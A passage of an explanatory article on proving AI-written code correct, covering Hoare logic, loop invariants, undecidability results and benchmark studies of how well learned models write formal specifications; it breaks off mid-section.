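# What learned models can and cannot supply in proving AI-written code correct

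## The parts of a program proof

Deductive verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written statement of its purpose requires. A test checks the program's result on one input, whereas a proof covers every input the statement allows, including those nobody thought to try. Shellshock, a security hole in the Unix shell Bash, went unnoticed for 25 years despite major testing efforts, according to *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025).

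The basic ideas date from the late 1960s. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) showed how to prove things about programs drawn as flowcharts, and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) extended the method to programs written as text. Few programmers adopted it, because it takes so much labour. According to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the operating-system core seL4, one of the method's best-known successes, needed about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. When the seL4 team later added one feature, re-verifying the system took around a person-year.

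Learned models (systems trained on data, here mostly large language models) have changed both the need for such proofs and the effort they take. By 2025 Google was reporting that AI helped create more than 30% of its software, and *TrustedCode* (Danial, 2026) cites a similar share for Python contributions to the code-hosting site GitHub. Learned models now also write more proofs than any person will read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's learned model, wrote 13 million lines of formal proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published a month later, covers proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The grounds for accepting unread code and proofs from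 a model that is often wrong differ from one part of a program proof to another, so this section first describes the parts.

### Specification and code

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. It usually has a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the results must then satisfy. For example, suppose a program divides a whole number a by a whole number b, giving a quotient q and a remainder r. The precondition is a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1. The postcondition is a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

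The code is the program itself. This one divides by subtracting b over and over and counting the subtractions:

```
q := 0;  r := a;
while r ≥ b do
    r := r − b;  q := q + 1
```

Hoare's paper uses the same program, with different letters, as its worked example. The notation for joining a program to its specification, now called a Hoare triple, also goes back to him. Its modern form, {P} S {Q}, means that if P is true when the program S starts, Q is true when S ends. Here P is the precondition, S is the three lines of code, and Q is the postcondition.

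The postcondition uniquely determines the result but leaves the method open, so a program could use subtraction, long division or a table of answers. To see that the result is unique, suppose two pairs q, r and q′, r′ both satisfy the postcondition for the same a and b. Then (q − q′)·b equals r′ − r. That difference lies strictly between −b and b, and the only multiple of b in that range is 0, so the two pairs are the same.

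With a = 17 and b = 5 the program runs as follows.

| Passes completed | q | r | q·b + r | Is r ≥ b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no, stop |

The result, 3 remainder 2, is correct. But the table checks only this one pair of inputs, and no finite set of such tables can cover every pair. The number of passes depends on a and b and has no upper limit, so a proof cannot trace the loop pass by pass.

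### Loop invariant and ranking function

The solution is in the fourth column of the table, where the value never changes. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. For the division program, the invariant is a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. Each pass subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q, so q·b + r stays the same.

The proof also needs a ranking function to show that the loop ends, because an invariant alone does not show this. A ranking function is a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. Here it is r, which goes 17, 12, 7, 2 in the table, and the invariant guarantees that r never drops below 0.

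Both ideas predate Floyd's work. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces them to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949 about a routine for computing factorials. Turing wanted the programmer to supply "definite assertions which can be checked individually" and a quantity that decreases until the machine stops, but he did not state invariants for the routine's two loops. Floyd made the method fully formal by requiring an assertion at some point in every loop and giving rules for getting from one assertion to the next.

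### Verification conditions

A verifier generates logical formulas, called verification conditions (Floyd's term), from the specification, the code, the invariant and the ranking function. If all these conditions are valid, meaning true for all values of the variables, the program is correct.

Hoare's rule for assignments removes the code from the proof by working backwards. For a statement to be true after `x := f`, the same statement with f in place of x must be true before it. In this program, the invariant a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0 should hold after the loop body. The last assignment in the body is `q := q + 1`, so a = (q + 1)·b + r and r ≥ 0 must hold before it. The assignment before that is `r := r − b`, so a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0 must hold at the top of the body. This is now a plain statement about numbers. Treating the rest of the program the same way gives four conditions.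 Neither a nor b changes during the run, so we can assume b ≥ 1 in all four.

- Start: if a ≥ 0, then a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0.
- Preservation: if a = q·b + r, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ b, then a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0.
- Exit: if a = q·b + r, r ≥ 0 and r < b, then a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.
- Termination: if a = q·b + r, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ b, then r − b < r.

Start holds because 0·b is 0. For preservation, (q + 1)·b + (r − b) expands to q·b + b + r − b, which simplifies to q·b + r and so equals a. The other part, r − b ≥ 0, is equivalent to r ≥ b. Exit holds because its conclusion repeats its assumptions. Termination holds because b is at least 1.

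We can prove that these four are enough by induction on the number of passes. The invariant is true before the first pass, by the start condition. If it is true after some number of passes and the loop runs again, it is still true after the next pass, by preservation. When the loop stops, the postcondition follows from the invariant, by the exit condition. The loop does stop, because r is a whole number that falls by at least 1 on each pass and never goes below 0.

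Start, preservation and exit together establish only partial correctness, which means that if the program ends, its result is right. Total correctness also requires that the program always ends, which is what the termination condition establishes. For example, if the precondition allowed b = 0, the program could subtract 0 from r forever. Start and preservation would still hold. Exit would hold too, because with b = 0 it applies only to states in which r is both at least 0 and less than 0, and no such state exists.

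Hoare's 1969 proof of the division program showed only partial correctness, and he pointed out that his rules "give no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates". To prove termination, Apt and Olderog assume that the divisor is positive and use r as the decreasing quantity. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre has written out the example for Why3, a modern verifier, in *Euclidean division*, and Floyd's separate version of it in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*. Floyd did treat termination, using a more complicated quantity than r because he wanted it to decrease at every statement, not just once per pass through the loop.

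### Solvers, proof assistants and kernels

The verification conditions for a real program can be far too many and too long to check by hand, so verifiers pass them to an SMT solver, an automatic program that tries to prove or refute such formulas and may return "unknown". Floyd already had something similar in mind, in which the programmer would label the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and a machine would fill in the remaining labels and attempt the proof. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes a typical modern chain. The tool translates annotated code into an intermediate language called Boogie, Boogie's own verifier generates the conditions, and the solver Z3 tries to prove them. If the proof fails, the program or its annotations may contain an error, or everything may be correct and the solver may have been unable to prove it. Even in principle, no solver can always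 avoid the second kind of failure.

Tools that work this way, such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Frama-C (for C), are called auto-active. The user writes specifications, invariants and hints into the program text, and a solver does the proving. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the user instead builds the proof in a formal language, and a small part of the software, the kernel, accepts or rejects it. Lean is a large system, but its creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that users need to trust only the kernel to trust a result. Users can also export a Lean proof and run it through other checkers.

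How much a learned model has to supply depends on the kind of tool. According to *WybeCoder* (2026), an auto-active tool needs the model to infer invariants and other hints, while a proof assistant needs the explicit proof. Relying on an auto-active tool's solver has drawbacks, however. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that sets the same problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean, points out that a Dafny user has to trust much more software than a Lean user. Donaldson notes that renaming a variable can make a solver fail on a proof that went through before, with little indication of what to change. Lean, by contrast, displays what remains to be proved after each step. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports that on the 77 AlgoVeri problems, the learned model Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, while a system built to search for Lean proofs interactively solved 62.3% in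 Lean. Gemini's low score in Lean was therefore probably due in large part to how it was using the tool.

### Finding and checking

Anyone can confirm that 17 divided by 5 is 3 remainder 2 by checking that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 and 2 < 5, without knowing who worked it out or how. Invariants, ranking functions and proofs can also be checked without knowing where they came from. The division program's invariant took some insight to find from the table, and invariants for harder loops may be very hard to find, but checking this one took only a few lines of algebra. Objects that a small program can check without trusting their author are called certificates.

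If a learned model proposes the slightly wrong invariant a = q·b + r and r ≥ 1, the start condition fails when a = 0. If it omits the bound on r and proposes only a = q·b + r, the start and preservation conditions hold, but the exit condition fails. For a = 17 and b = 5, the values q = 4 and r = −3 satisfy 17 = 4·5 − 3, and −3 is less than 5, but −3 is not a valid remainder. The program never reaches that state, but the proposed invariant does not rule it out.

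The check can reject a true statement. For example, q ≤ a holds throughout the run, but on its own it fails preservation because it allows a state with q = a = 17 and r = b = 5, from which the next pass takes q to 18. The check accepts only inductive invariants, those whose truth after a pass follows from their truth before it. It is therefore sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim.

This is why the unreliability of learned models does so little damage here. A wrong invariant or proof wastes computing time, but the checker rejects it. Donaldson treats the learned model as a generator of candidates whose errors can at worst waste resources, provided the checker works correctly. Checkers have faults, however, and proofs can have holes. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the output of learned models for `sorry`, a word in Lean that stands in for a missing proof. *Zero-Trust Formal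 Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. The project accepts them only because a proof assistant or a verified checker does. Humans set the intent and reviewed the specifications.

They kept that task because the check offers no protection there. Delete "r < b" from the postcondition of the division program, so that it requires only a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. The following program now satisfies it:

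```
q := 0;  r := a
```

The program returns 0 remainder 17 for 17 and 5. The proof consists only of the start condition. Any solver or kernel will correctly accept it, because the program does meet the specification. But the specification no longer matches what anyone means by division. A verifier can compare an invariant with the code and the code with the specification, but it cannot formally check the specification against its source, which is only somebody's intention or a document in ordinary language. One could write a further formal specification and prove that the two agree, but the new one could not be formally checked against that source either.

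Some mistakes in a specification show up during the proof. If the postcondition required 0 < r, the proof would fail for 10 divided by 5, and someone would have to work out whether the code or the specification was wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that quantifies over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it cannot be proved because it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that leaves the statement provable, such as dropping "r < b", will not be exposed this way. The risk is greater when one learned model writes both the specification and the code, because the same misunderstanding can enter both and the two will then agree.

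Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is "whether it accomplishes the intentions of ...", and he recognized that his techniques apply only if someone can state those intentions rigorously. For division that is easy, because the definition of a remainder is well known. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and proved, reports a harder case. A specification departed from the published standard it was supposed to express, which caused a defect in the encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. The paper ranks this kind of mismatch as the largest risk remaining once proofs are easy to produce, and proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose.

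## What undecidability rules out, and for whom

No solver can prove every correct program correct, for a reason that Alan Turing found in the 1930s. The same limit applies to people if a checker has to accept their proofs, and nobody has shown that people do better without a checker. Undecidability therefore does not show that a person has to step in where algorithms fail.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

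The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives in a slightly different form, assumes that such an algorithm exists and uses it to build a program that defeats it. Call the algorithm `halts`. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself:

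```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) then loop forever
    else stop
```

If `contrary` stops when run on its own text, `halts` must have predicted that it would not. If it loops forever, `halts` must have predicted that it would stop. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose, for example, that an algorithm could tell which programs divide correctly. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we could write a new program that takes a and b, runs p on x, ignores the outcome and then divides a by b. The new program divides correctly if p stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. Applying the algorithm to the new program would therefore solve the halting problem for p and x. The same construction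 works for any other such property.

Both theorems concern a single algorithm that must be right about every program. They don't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the division program. A developer who wants a proof can choose a program that has an easy one, and so can anyone who hopes to build provably safe AI. Rice's theorem also covers only what a program computes. An algorithm can easily tell whether a program's text contains a loop, or whether Lean's kernel accepts the proof file that comes with it.

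### What a finite amount of evidence can settle

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. Logicians rank them by how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate to state them. Σ1 questions have the form "is there a number such that ...", Π1 questions the form "is it true for every number that ...", and Π2 questions the form "for every number, is there another such that ...". In each form, an algorithm must be able to check the part marked "..." for any particular numbers. In the table, we assume that an algorithm can check the precondition and postcondition for any particular values, as it can for division.

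| Question | What a "yes" means | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program stop on this input? | There is a number of steps after which it has stopped. | Σ1 |
| Does this claim have a proof in this system? | There is a text that the kernel accepts as its proof. | Σ1 |
| Is the program partially correct? | For every allowed input and every number of steps, if the program has stopped by then, its result is right. | Π1 |
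| Is the program totally correct? | For every allowed input, there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped with the right result. | Π2 |

Testing can refute partial correctness with one wrong result but cannot confirm it, however many runs succeed. Total correctness is harder because a program can also fail by running forever, which nobody can observe by waiting. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, notes that total correctness is Π2-complete, meaning that every other Π2 question reduces to it. Kim proves that whether any program meets a given specification is a Σ3 question, one level higher. Even someone who could verify any program instantly would have to try candidates one by one, and the search would never end if no correct program existed. If the program only has to be right on a finite list of examples, the question drops to Σ1.

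The Σ1 questions are exactly those for which every "yes" has a certificate, because a Σ1 statement says that something exists which passes a mechanical check. Partial correctness is not among them. Let S be a program with its input fixed inside it, and take the precondition "true", which every state satisfies, and the postcondition "false", which no state satisfies. The triple {true} S {false} holds exactly when S never stops. If every true triple had a certificate, we could run S while going through all possible certificates for {true} S {false}. Eventually either S would stop or a certificate would turn up, which would solve the halting problem. Winskel's *Completeness of the Hoare rules* uses the same triple to show that no proof system proves all the true claims of partial correctness and no false ones, so every sound system fails to prove some correct programs correct.

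### Speed and reach

In principle, finding a proof that exists takes no intelligence. A program can generate all texts in order of length and check each one with the kernel, and it will eventually find a proof of any claim that has one. So this program can prove every claim that a learned model can prove using the same kernel. This is true however the model works, and it is also true of a mathematician who submits proofs to that kernel.

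Learned models speed up the search for a proof, and in practice that speed determines whether a proof can be found at all. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, too many for any physical computer to check one by one, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was vastly longer than 1,000 characters.

A proof system can prove more only if it is given new axioms. For any sound proof system H, we can write a program `seek` that reads the text of a program p and searches all the proofs in H for one showing that p never stops when run on its own text. `seek` stops if it finds such a proof and otherwise runs forever. If `seek` stopped when run on its own text, H would contain a proof that it does not stop, and that proof would be false. Since H is sound, `seek` runs forever on its own text, and H has no proof that it does. Anyone who trusts H can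 see that this is true and add it as an axiom. But the enlarged system has its own `seek` program, and it cannot prove that this new program runs forever on its own text.

A learned model can write down the new axiom as easily as a person can. But the old system has no certificate for it, so the kernel cannot check whether it is a good addition.

### Cook's theorem and the oracle

A proof may be missing because of a gap in Hoare's rules for programs or in the mathematics they rely on. Apt and Olderog point out that even proving x ≠ 1 after `x := 0` requires the fact that 0 ≠ 1, which Hoare's rules do not supply. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, showed that for a simple language with loops, the rules are sufficient to prove every true claim of partial correctness under two assumptions. The first is that an oracle, an imagined source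 of correct answers, supplies the truth or falsity of every statement in the assertion language. The second is that this language is expressive, which means that for every program and precondition it can describe the states in which the program may end.

The hard step in the proof is the loop, where Cook has to show that a suitable invariant always exists. His invariant is, in effect, that the variables have values they could have after some number of passes from an allowed start. This is true at the start, each pass preserves it, and if the program is correct, it implies the postcondition on exit.

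Writing it as a formula of arithmetic requires describing a run of any length in a language whose variables stand only for single numbers. Kurt Gödel had found a way to encode a whole sequence as two numbers. For example, 2,038,527 and 18 encode the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 that r takes when the division program divides 17 by 5. The second number gives the divisors 1 + 18, 1 + 2·18, 1 + 3·18 and 1 + 4·18, which are 19, 37, 55 and 73. Dividing 2,038,527 by each of them leaves the remainders 17, 12, 7 and 2. Every finite sequence of natural numbers has such a pair, so "there is a run that leads here" can be written as "there are two numbers such that ...".

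Such an invariant is nearly useless in practice because it only restates what the loop does. For division, the short invariant a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0 serves the same purpose. Cook's theorem guarantees that an invariant exists but doesn't provide a way to find a convenient one.

The encoding also needs multiplication. Arithmetic with addition alone is decidable, but Cook observed that it cannot express what loops compute. If it could, its decision procedure would solve the halting problem. An assertion language for programs over whole numbers therefore cannot be both decidable and expressive.

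For ordinary arithmetic, the oracle is the set of all true statements about whole numbers. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can list this set, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines it. It therefore lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, whereas partial correctness with decidable conditions was only Π1, because Cook allows any statement of arithmetic as a postcondition, however many quantifiers it has. Winskel notes that a program that does nothing satisfies the postcondition B exactly when B is true, so proving all true triples would mean proving every true statement of arithmetic. *On Completeness Results of Hoare Logic Relative to the Standard Model* (2017) cites Bergstra and Tucker's result that, of all the theories that extend the usual axioms of arithmetic, only the full set of truths makes Hoare's logic complete, at least under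 one definition of completeness.

In a real verifier, an SMT solver takes the place of the oracle. It has decision procedures for fragments such as arithmetic with only addition, and heuristics for much of the rest. When these fail, it returns "unknown" or times out. Even the division program falls outside the addition-only fragment, because q·b multiplies two variables, although proving its conditions requires no more than expanding a bracket.

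### Languages that no such system covers

Cook's language had no recursive procedures. His student Gorelick extended the theorem to them, but in 1979 Edmund Clarke showed that it does not extend to every language. Apt and Olderog list the five features that together make the theorem fail: procedures passed as parameters, recursion, static scope (a name refers to the declaration around it in the program text), global variables in procedure bodies, and procedures declared inside other procedures. ALGOL 60 and Pascal have all five.

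Clarke's proof holds even when the oracle is an ordinary program. It restricts every variable to 0 or 1, so an algorithm can check any assertion by trying all the values. If Hoare-style rules proved every true triple, listing the proofs of {true} S {false} would identify every program that never stops. Running each program on its finitely many inputs would identify all the others. Together, the two lists would make it decidable whether a program runs forever.

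This is decidable for a plain loop over such variables, because the program has finitely many states and must loop forever once it repeats one. But a program with all five features can store any amount of information in a chain of unfinished procedure calls and read it back from the far end. It can therefore simulate a queue machine, a simple kind of computer whose halting problem is undecidable. So no sound system of Hoare-style rules can be complete for these languages, even with the oracle.

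Clarke also claimed that dropping any one feature would restore completeness. Langmaack and Olderog found a mistake in his argument for languages without global variables, and that case was not settled in his favour until 1989, in a paper of more than 90 pages. His negative result applies to syntax-directed rules of a particular kind, but it still means that a language designer can make programs harder to verify in a way that a better solver cannot fix.

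### Predicting an answer and certifying it

Despite these limits, a learned model can guess well whether a program terminates. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested learned models on 2,328 C programs from an annual verification competition, asking whether each one stops on all inputs. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on the terminating programs and 0.97 on the others, on a scale (F1) where 1 means no mistakes. That works out to about two programs in a hundred wrong or unanswered. *CWM* (2025) reports about 94% for two open-weights learned models on an easier set of Python programs. The CWM team had expected the task to be difficult because termination is undecidable.

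Undecidability guarantees only that every algorithm fails on some programs, and these benchmarks evidently contain few of the programs on which a good predictor fails. But a learned model run with fixed settings is an algorithm, so Turing's proof shows how to build a program that defeats it. The program contains a copy of the model, uses it to predict whether the program will stop, and does the opposite. Benchmarks don't include such programs, but an attacker who writes the code can look for much simpler ones that the model gets wrong. The model's average error rate then doesn't indicate how likely it is to be wrong about the attacker's program.

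Sultan and colleagues also required evidence for each program that the learned model judged non-terminating. The model had to supply a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could follow forever, and a verification tool checked the graph. GPT-5's graph passed for only 41% of the non-terminating programs it had identified correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well. All of GPT-5's graphs were well formed, so formatting errors don't explain its failures. The requirement to supply a graph may have caused some of the failures. On 40 short programs, Claude got 87% right at the first attempt when it could instead state a condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, compared with 80% when it had to supply graphs.

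For programs judged to terminate, the test required no evidence, so the score of 0.98 does not show how often GPT-5 could have produced a ranking function. Both learned models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Even if they were right 99.9% of the time, their predictions would not be proofs, because a user who has only the prediction cannot tell which answers are wrong. Predictions are still useful for guiding a search. If a learned model predicts that a loop will run forever, the search for an input that makes it do so can come before the search for a ranking function, and a wrong prediction wastes only time.

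### Whether a person can do better

The fact that no algorithm can decide a question shows that a person is needed only if people can decide it. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds have a power that machines lack, and Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. They argued that for any consistent machine that produces theorems of arithmetic, Gödel's method gives a sentence that the machine cannot prove but a person can see is true, so the mind is not that machine. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard reply that the sentence is true only if the machine is consistent. If people are machines, they would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Paul Benacerraf added that such a system might be too complicated for anyone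 to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people are not inconsistent in the relevant sense, because they drop a contradiction once they notice it, but few logicians have found this answer sufficient. Raatikainen lists Putnam, Boolos, Davis, Feferman and Shapiro among those who have argued against Lucas and Penrose, and according to Koellner even Gödel did not claim that his theorems show the mind cannot be mechanized.

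The `seek` program raises the same dispute on a small scale. A person who believes that H is sound can conclude that `seek` never stops, but that conclusion is only as justified as the belief, and a learned model can draw it from the same premise. Even if Lucas were right, verification would gain little, because a kernel checks only formal proofs and whatever the person saw to be true would have to be added as an axiom.

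### When no proof turns up

When a proof search fails, even if neither the program nor the specification is at fault, a slightly longer search might find a proof, or the proof system might contain none. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases every time. Whoever runs the search must still choose between searching further and changing the goal everyone is working toward.

Learned models can take over all of the search for a proof, including trying other invariants or lemmas. Rewriting the code also counts as search, because the new version must still be proved to meet the same specification. For example, if proof attempts fail for long division, one may succeed for repeated subtraction. However, the new program may be far slower. If the specification doesn't cover speed, the checker won't flag the slowdown, and somebody has to decide whether it matters.

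Refusing the program is always safe for whoever would have run it, but refusing in such cases means rejecting some correct programs. How many correct programs to give up for certainty is a choice that depends on what the programs are for.

Restricting the language rules out many programs in advance. *Towards Assurance-Driven Architectural Decomposition of Software Systems* (2021) proposes separating computations, which should end, from the parts of a system that coordinate them and may run indefinitely. The computations can then use a language in which every program terminates. This restriction excludes some functions that always give an answer, although the paper argues that designers lose nothing because Donald Knuth's definition of an algorithm already requires it to end. If the programs of such a language are numbered, one excluded function is the one that runs program n on input n and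 adds 1. It always gives an answer, but no program in the language computes it, because its result differs from that of each program n on input n.

Restricting attention to programs that always terminate makes total correctness the same as partial correctness. This lowers it from Π2 to Π1, but it is still undecidable. For any program M, one can write a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped and 0 if not. This program always terminates, and it meets the specification "the result is always 0" exactly when M never stops.

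A runtime check lets us prove a weaker guarantee instead. Suppose nobody can prove that a division routine is correct. We can add a final step that tests whether a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, and reports an error if not. It is then easy to prove that the program never returns a wrong answer, whatever the routine does. But the program may return no answer, and it needs a time limit if the routine might loop forever. An error message that is harmless in a spreadsheet may be dangerous in a flight controller, so whether "right or an error" is good enough again depends on our goals. The method also works only where a program can test the postcondition with a reasonable amount of computation.

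The last option is to accept an axiom, such as the soundness of H or an unproved mathematical statement on which a verification condition depends. A learned model may be very good at searching for an axiom that would complete the proof, but deciding to rely on that axiom is not a search problem, because no checker verifies the decision. If the axiom contradicts the existing ones, every claim becomes provable, including the claim that `q := 0; r := a` divides correctly.

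## Writing the specification

A specification, like a new axiom, enters the proof unchecked. It has to match what somebody wants, and no proof can show that it does. An invariant, by contrast, has to fit the code, and a proof has to establish a formula that somebody has already written down.

Without `r < b`, the postcondition of the division program accepts other wrong programs besides `q := 0; r := a`. For 17 divided by 5, it accepts 0 remainder 17, 1 remainder 12 and 2 remainder 7, as well as the correct answer, 3 remainder 2. The division program passes through the first three states before reaching its answer, so a version that stops early at any of them counts as correct.

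### Four kinds of error

The precondition and the postcondition can each demand too much or too little. The division program has a simple example of each error.

| Error | Example | Consequence | Does a proof attempt expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition demands too little | "r < b" is missing | Wrong answers count as right | No |
| Postcondition demands too much | 0 < r instead of 0 ≤ r | 10 divided by 5 has no acceptable answer | Yes, the proof fails |
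| Precondition demands too much | b ≥ 2 instead of b ≥ 1 | The program may do anything when b = 1 | No |
| Precondition demands too little | b ≥ 0 instead of b ≥ 1 | Division by 0 has no acceptable answer | Yes, the proof fails |

Unlike an extra postcondition, an extra precondition makes the specification weaker, because the program may do anything on the inputs that the precondition excludes. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the specification.

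Both errors that a proof attempt fails to expose make the specification weaker, which also makes the proof easier to find.

### Specifications for contest problems

To measure how often learned models make these errors, researchers need problems whose right and wrong behaviour is already known. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 such problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each one, the model read the English description and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. It could run the verifier on three sample tests and revise its work, within limits of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

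The team then ran the specification on a larger set of tests, which averaged 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones per problem. The specification passed only if it accepted or rejected every one correctly. Verus specifications are logical formulas that don't normally run, so the team extended a feature of Verus that compiles them into ordinary Rust code. Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs. Hacks are useful because they target mistakes that a competent programmer has made or might make.

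One problem asks for a program that pairs up the whole numbers from l to r so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. The postcondition that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote required only that the two numbers not both be even. Every acceptable pair satisfies it, but so does (3, 6), whose members are both divisible by 3. A verifier could therefore certify an incorrect program that pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. The two numbers in each of these pairs add up to l + r, which is odd because the problem guarantees that r − l is odd, so one of them is always odd and the postcondition always holds. For the numbers from 3 to 6, the program returns (4, 5) and the unacceptable pair (3, 6).

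Another problem gives a list of stick lengths and asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a formula for comparing two rectangles by this measure but never used it, so its postcondition accepted any rectangle that the sticks can form. For one list, it accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, although the sticks could also form a square of side 1, with a value of 16. Kimi K2.6's postcondition required only that the answer consist of two pairs of equal numbers. Given sticks of lengths 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, it accepted 12, 12, 1, 1, although the list contains no stick of length 12.

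In a third problem, the input is a set of n rectangles, and the program must find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. The description guarantees that such a point exists. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that check each rectangle's coordinates but omit this guarantee. Their preconditions therefore allow an input of three squares, no two of which share a point. No program can answer correctly for that input, so nobody could prove a correct program against a specification that combined this precondition with the right postcondition.

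Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a postcondition that rejected right answers. The task was to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in at least one of several circles, all centred on the x-axis. Gemini's postcondition computed the count itself, by cutting the circles into horizontal strips, sorting the strips and merging those that overlap. For a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centred at 1, it rejected the correct answer, 13. A specification that contains a whole algorithm can have bugs, just as a program can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simpler postcondition that worked. For each x, it found the greatest whole-number height h that any circle reaches and counted 2h + 1 points. In the example, the columns from x = −2 to x = 2 contribute 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 points, which add up to 13.

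The table below gives the scores of the six learned models. Its last column counts only the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs, which the specification should accept.

| Learned model | Passed all tests | Accepted everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
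| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The last three models scored low partly because they had trouble with the language, and many of their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex has the widest gap between the two columns. More than two in five of its failed specifications accepted every correct example but also accepted at least one incorrect one. A test suite with only correct examples would have missed all of these failures. The tests are finite, so some specifications that passed may still be wrong. The models are also several releases old, and newer ones probably do better.

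### Why a good programmer can write a bad specification

Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one right output. The model solved 153 of them when asked for a Python program instead, so the difficulty of the problems does not fully explain the failures.

One reason, according to Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, is that a description such as "returns a sorted copy of the list" states what the program does but doesn't directly state how to recognize a right result, as a postcondition must. If a learned model writes only "the result has the same length as the list", its postcondition is true of a correct program, but a program that sorts the list backwards also satisfies it. They tested 24 learned models on 40 tasks, with Python functions as specifications, and none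 formalized all 40 correctly. Preconditions were generally easier than postconditions.

Repeated attempts help less with writing specifications than with other parts of verification. In three separate runs on the full set of Codeforces problems, GPT-5.3-Codex produced a passing specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems, but in all three runs for only 34.8%. If the model had been writing invariants, the higher figure would matter, because a solver could identify the attempt that worked. Nothing comparable can identify the right specification unless someone has already collected tests like those from Codeforces.

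A learned model's judgment is not a reliable check on a specification. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests, or about a quarter. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. The next section covers better ways to detect bad specifications.

### When the code is wrong too

The program often exists before the specification is written, and a learned model can read it alongside the requirement. This helps with the proof, because the code shows which variables and loops it must cover. But if the code has a bug, the model may copy it into the specification.

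Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs that human contestants had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 903 were wrong. Three learned models received the requirement and the code, without being told whether the code was correct, and wrote specifications for the verifier Frama-C. A wrong program must fail verification against a faithful specification, so if it passes, the specification is unfaithful.

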